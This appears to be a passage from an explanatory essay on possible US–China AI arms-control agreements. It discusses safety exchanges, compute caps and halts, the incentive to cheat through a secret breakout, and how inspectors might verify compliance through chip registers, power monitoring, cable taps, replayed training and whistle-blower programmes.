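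American and Chinese experts have proposed similar exchanges on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange about cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems that would exclude export controls and access to American models. A Chinese expert whose views appear in AI Safety in China proposes exchanges on incident reporting, model evaluation and loss of control. Unofficial talks have covered some of these topics for years. Brookings (2026) says its own dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing has survived because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

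The American government may have trouble delivering its half of the exchange. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) puts the budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre, at just $10 million. An order that Trump signed in June asks companies to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary, so the government can't promise China the results.

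An agreement to keep weapons under human control could prevent a war started by a software error. Each side would gain from knowing that the other's missiles would not respond automatically to a false alarm. But cheating is easy, because a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. Both countries would also be strongly tempted to cheat, because jamming does not stop an autonomous drone. Weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities.

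Commanders could also break the rule without meaning to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions must stay with humans. The promise about nuclear weapons is the most believable part of such an agreement, mainly because leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine decide whether to use them.

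### Limits on training, and a halt

The two governments could slow the race itself by capping the compute a developer may use to train one model, requiring safety tests before a company deploys a model widely, or imposing the same cooling-off period on both countries. Both would gain time for safety research. China would also have less reason to fear sudden American dominance, and the United States could slow down without being overtaken.

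A country could cheat by hiding a data centre, or by training a model in a declared one while claiming that the chips were answering customers' questions. It could also make rapid progress under a cap on compute by improving its algorithms. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Even if inspectors could prove that a developer stayed under the cap, somebody would still have to show that models trained under it are safe.

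A halt to developing superintelligence would be the most far-reaching limit. If the halt held, neither country could use superintelligence to dominate the other or lose control of it, but both would give up or postpone the medicines and wealth it might bring. US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. The Trump administration opposes any such measure.

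A halt would be harder to check than a cap, because it would have to cover the research that makes training more efficient. Much of that research needs few chips, and some needs none. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had a similar weakness. It banned weapons that a country could develop in ordinary-looking laboratories, and it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

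Political opposition to a halt might weaken after a serious scare. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis led bitter rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Less than a year later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Ferguson also draws on that period in arguing for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control. An AI accident might have the same effect if it was frightening enough to change minds and small enough to survive, but nobody can plan on such an accident.

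### The breakout objection

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that any agreement to limit superintelligence would be extremely unstable in a close race because breakout would be too easy and the reward too great. Breakout means suddenly breaking the agreement to reach a decisive capability before others can respond. Governments that feared superintelligence enough to limit it would also understand that a head start of a few months might bring dominance, and each would expect the other to think the same.

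If one hidden AI project could bring dominance, an agreement to limit AI would need far better checks than nuclear arms control did. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, each already had thousands of warheads. A few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much, so both could accept imperfect checks.

How much better depends on what a successful breakout is worth. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth *R* to a country, that a successful secret breakout is worth *B*, and that getting caught in time leaves it with *P*. If the chance of getting caught is *d*, cheating pays when

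(1 − *d*) × *B* + *d* × *P* > *R*

If *R* = 20, *B* = 100 and *P* = −10, cheating is the better choice unless the chance of detection is above about 73 percent. If a breakout is worth 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold rises to 97 percent.

But a government might not trust its own hurried, secret project. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control, an outcome it values at −1,000. A breakout that would otherwise be worth 100 is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. That is less than the agreement is worth, so the government would not cheat even if nobody was watching. A government that valued dominance at 1,000 instead of 100 would still cheat unless the chance of detection was above 96 percent. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strongest when governments badly want dominance and are confident they can control what they build.

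Detection also limits what a cheater can gain, because the other country can restart its own work. Suppose the two countries are equally advanced and inspectors discover after a month that one is cheating. The cheater's systems would be about 6 percent more capable if AI capability doubles every year, but twice as capable if it doubles every month. An agreement is therefore much safer if it takes effect before an intelligence explosion begins.

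Detection cannot prevent an open breakout, in which a country expels the inspectors and uses its declared data centres to exceed the agreed limits. In about two weeks, a million Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed could match the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. One training run of that size would not produce a superintelligence, but it shows how little warning the other side might have. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar danger by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium, so that Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb.

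An AI agreement could lengthen the warning time in the same way, by limiting how many advanced chips each country has or by keeping some of them in neutral countries. Engineers could also fit chips with locks that open only if both governments consent. Baker and colleagues are cautious about tools that can both monitor chips and switch them off, because whoever controlled such tools would have great power over other people's computers. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The threat of sabotage would remain if all these measures failed.

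### Beijing's fear of second place

Beijing has its own reason to refuse an agreement, since rules that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States "must stay ahead". Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said in September that a fair relationship excludes pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages" and that a reciprocal one has no hierarchy, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*. The Chinese expert quoted in *AI Safety in China* says that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone.

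The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an arrangement of this kind. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. Japan accepted at first, partly because it could not afford a naval race, but many of its officers resented the ratio. In 1934 Japan announced it would leave the treaty.

If both countries had the same cap on the size of a training run, China could catch up to the cap while American laboratories waited. If both had to pause for 90 days between generations of models, China would stay as far behind as before. So the United States will presumably prefer pauses, and China a cap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the two countries may not be able to agree on much more than the modest results of the September summit. He thinks talks are difficult because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch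 up.

Chips could be part of a bargain. Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors could verify how a foreign buyer used American chips, the United States might not need sweeping export bans. China would get compute it is short of, American companies would earn more, and the United States would learn what Chinese laboratories were doing with the chips. But the chips would stay in China if Beijing later expelled the inspectors. MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep export controls out of the talks makes sense for an exchange of technical advice, but negotiators could hardly leave chips out of an agreement on training limits.

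China also has proposals for governing AI worldwide. At Geneva its delegation called for the United Nations to play the leading role, according to the Chinese account that Geopolitechs translated. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 stresses every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes efforts to obstruct other countries' progress, an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai. At a conference there a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

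These proposals would give poorer countries more access to AI and more say in its rules. They would also help China spread its technology and weaken support for American export controls. They do little to prevent a race to superintelligence, because they focus on development and participation and don't cap frontier training. Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" makes American support unlikely. But the argument over the United Nations hasn't stopped China from negotiating directly with the United States, so it need not prevent a deal between the two.

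### Counting chips and watching power

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared AI work is what the country claims, and that it has no undeclared work. Their RAND working paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so inspectors could ignore universities and small companies. They propose six layers of checks:

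| Layer | What it would do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip has run | Unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Compare the data passing through with the declared work | Analysis methods and trusted devices |
| Sensors such as power meters | Check that the declared work adds up to the total | Reliable estimates, sensors and trusted computers |
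| Whistle-blower programmes | Let staff report violations | Loyalty to the project |
| Interviews with staff | Find inconsistencies | Skilled liars |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence from spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The layers are most effective in combination. If each layer independently had only a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have a 98 percent chance, and the last three alone would have an 88 percent chance. In the earlier example, an 88 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter a country that values a breakout at 100, but not one that values it at 1,000. The real figures would be lower if the layers failed together. For example, a police state might frighten its engineers so badly that they neither reported violations nor admitted them in interviews.

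Counting chips would be the natural place to start, because so few factories make the best ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Inspectors could build a register of chips from sales records and serial numbers, then visit data centres to check it. They could also watch the factories, as American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk for 13 years under a 1987 treaty. The count would be least certain in China, where some chips are smuggled American ones and others come from Chinese factories.

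If a country has a million H100s and the count is off by 1 percent, it could hide 10,000 chips. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about four years on those chips, compared with about five months on 100,000. An error of 1 percent might be tolerable at first, but it would matter more as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for the same result fell to a third every year, a run started after one year would take 16 months on the 10,000 chips, and one started after two years would take about five. The governments would therefore have to keep lowering any cap on compute and keep improving the count.

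Electricity use could reveal a large hidden site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 14 megawatts, which could pass for a factory. Because satellite pictures are less reliable than the six layers, Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement.

Manufacturers already know where they send their chips, so a register of new chips could probably start within months of an agreement. Tracing chips already sold would take perhaps a year or two, and some would never be found.

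### Confirming what a chip has computed

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out what its chips are computing. Power meters could provide some evidence, since a large training run keeps chips busy day and night, while demand from customers rises and falls. But a company could disguise the pattern by running other work at quiet times, so inspectors need a way to check the computation without taking a copy of the model.

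One way to check a training run is to repeat small parts of it. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved version, along with fingerprints of the data and code. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it would change if the developer later substituted different contents. The inspectors pick some intervals at random. A separate computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and checks that the result matches the next saved version.

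Inspectors can catch a developer who lies about a noticeable part of a training run by repeating very little of it. If the developer misreports 5 percent of the training intervals, repeating 50 chosen at random will uncover at least one false report 92 percent of the time. If the training had 10,000 intervals, repeating 50 would take 0.5 percent of the original compute.

A dishonest developer might declare one training run truthfully and secretly run a second project on the same chips. To detect this, inspectors would estimate the data centre's total computation from its power use and compare it with the declared work. But chips never run at their full rated speed, so a developer could cheat by understating the speed it achieves. If it claims 30 percent of the rated speed but gets 40, it can hide a quarter of its computation. Baker and colleagues list several problems that researchers still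 have to solve, including how to estimate achievable speed more accurately and how to detect code and data designed to fool the repeated training.

Inspectors could get separate evidence from taps on the cables between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors could compare the traffic with what the declared work should produce. Some taps could be added to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

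American companies would understandably object to a Chinese-made device in their data centres, and Chinese companies to an American one. Baker and colleagues recommend devices that both sides have examined and that can reveal very little. Nuclear scientists, who have worked on a similar problem for decades, have built prototype detectors that measure a warhead's radiation but show only a green or red light, so an inspector can confirm that it is a warhead without learning its design. An AI inspector could similarly learn whether a limit had been kept without seeing the model's weights.

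Security features inside the chips could leave the least room for error, because the chips would record their own work. They would also take the longest to introduce. A new chip typically takes two or three years to go from design to mass production, and older chips would still be in use then. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, three years later the older chips would make up an eighth of it. That suggests secure chips would take about five or six years to dominate, unless governments paid to replace the old ones. Sensors and taps could be ready sooner, perhaps in two or three years with serious funding, but this is a guess because the hardest part is research.

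Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both the chip features and the external devices for checking compliance until research on them has made substantial progress. They want governments to fund that research now, run trials with willing companies and hire experts to try to defeat the resulting tools. The two governments could start this work before they agree on any limit. A joint trial in one American and one Chinese data centre would show whether either government was willing to let inspectors in.

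### People who might talk

Whistle-blower programmes are the closest to ready, because they need no new technology. An agreement could require both countries to let staff report violations privately to an international body, and to protect those who do. That protection would be hard to guarantee. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A Chinese engineer would risk at least as much, and an American who gave technical secrets to a foreign inspector might be charged with espionage.

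The more people know that a project breaks the agreement, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 100 people know, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent. With ten people, it is 18 percent. A frontier project today needs hundreds of staff, but AI is taking over more of their work. A government that could train its next model with a handful of loyal engineers and thousands of AI agents would have far fewer people who might report it.
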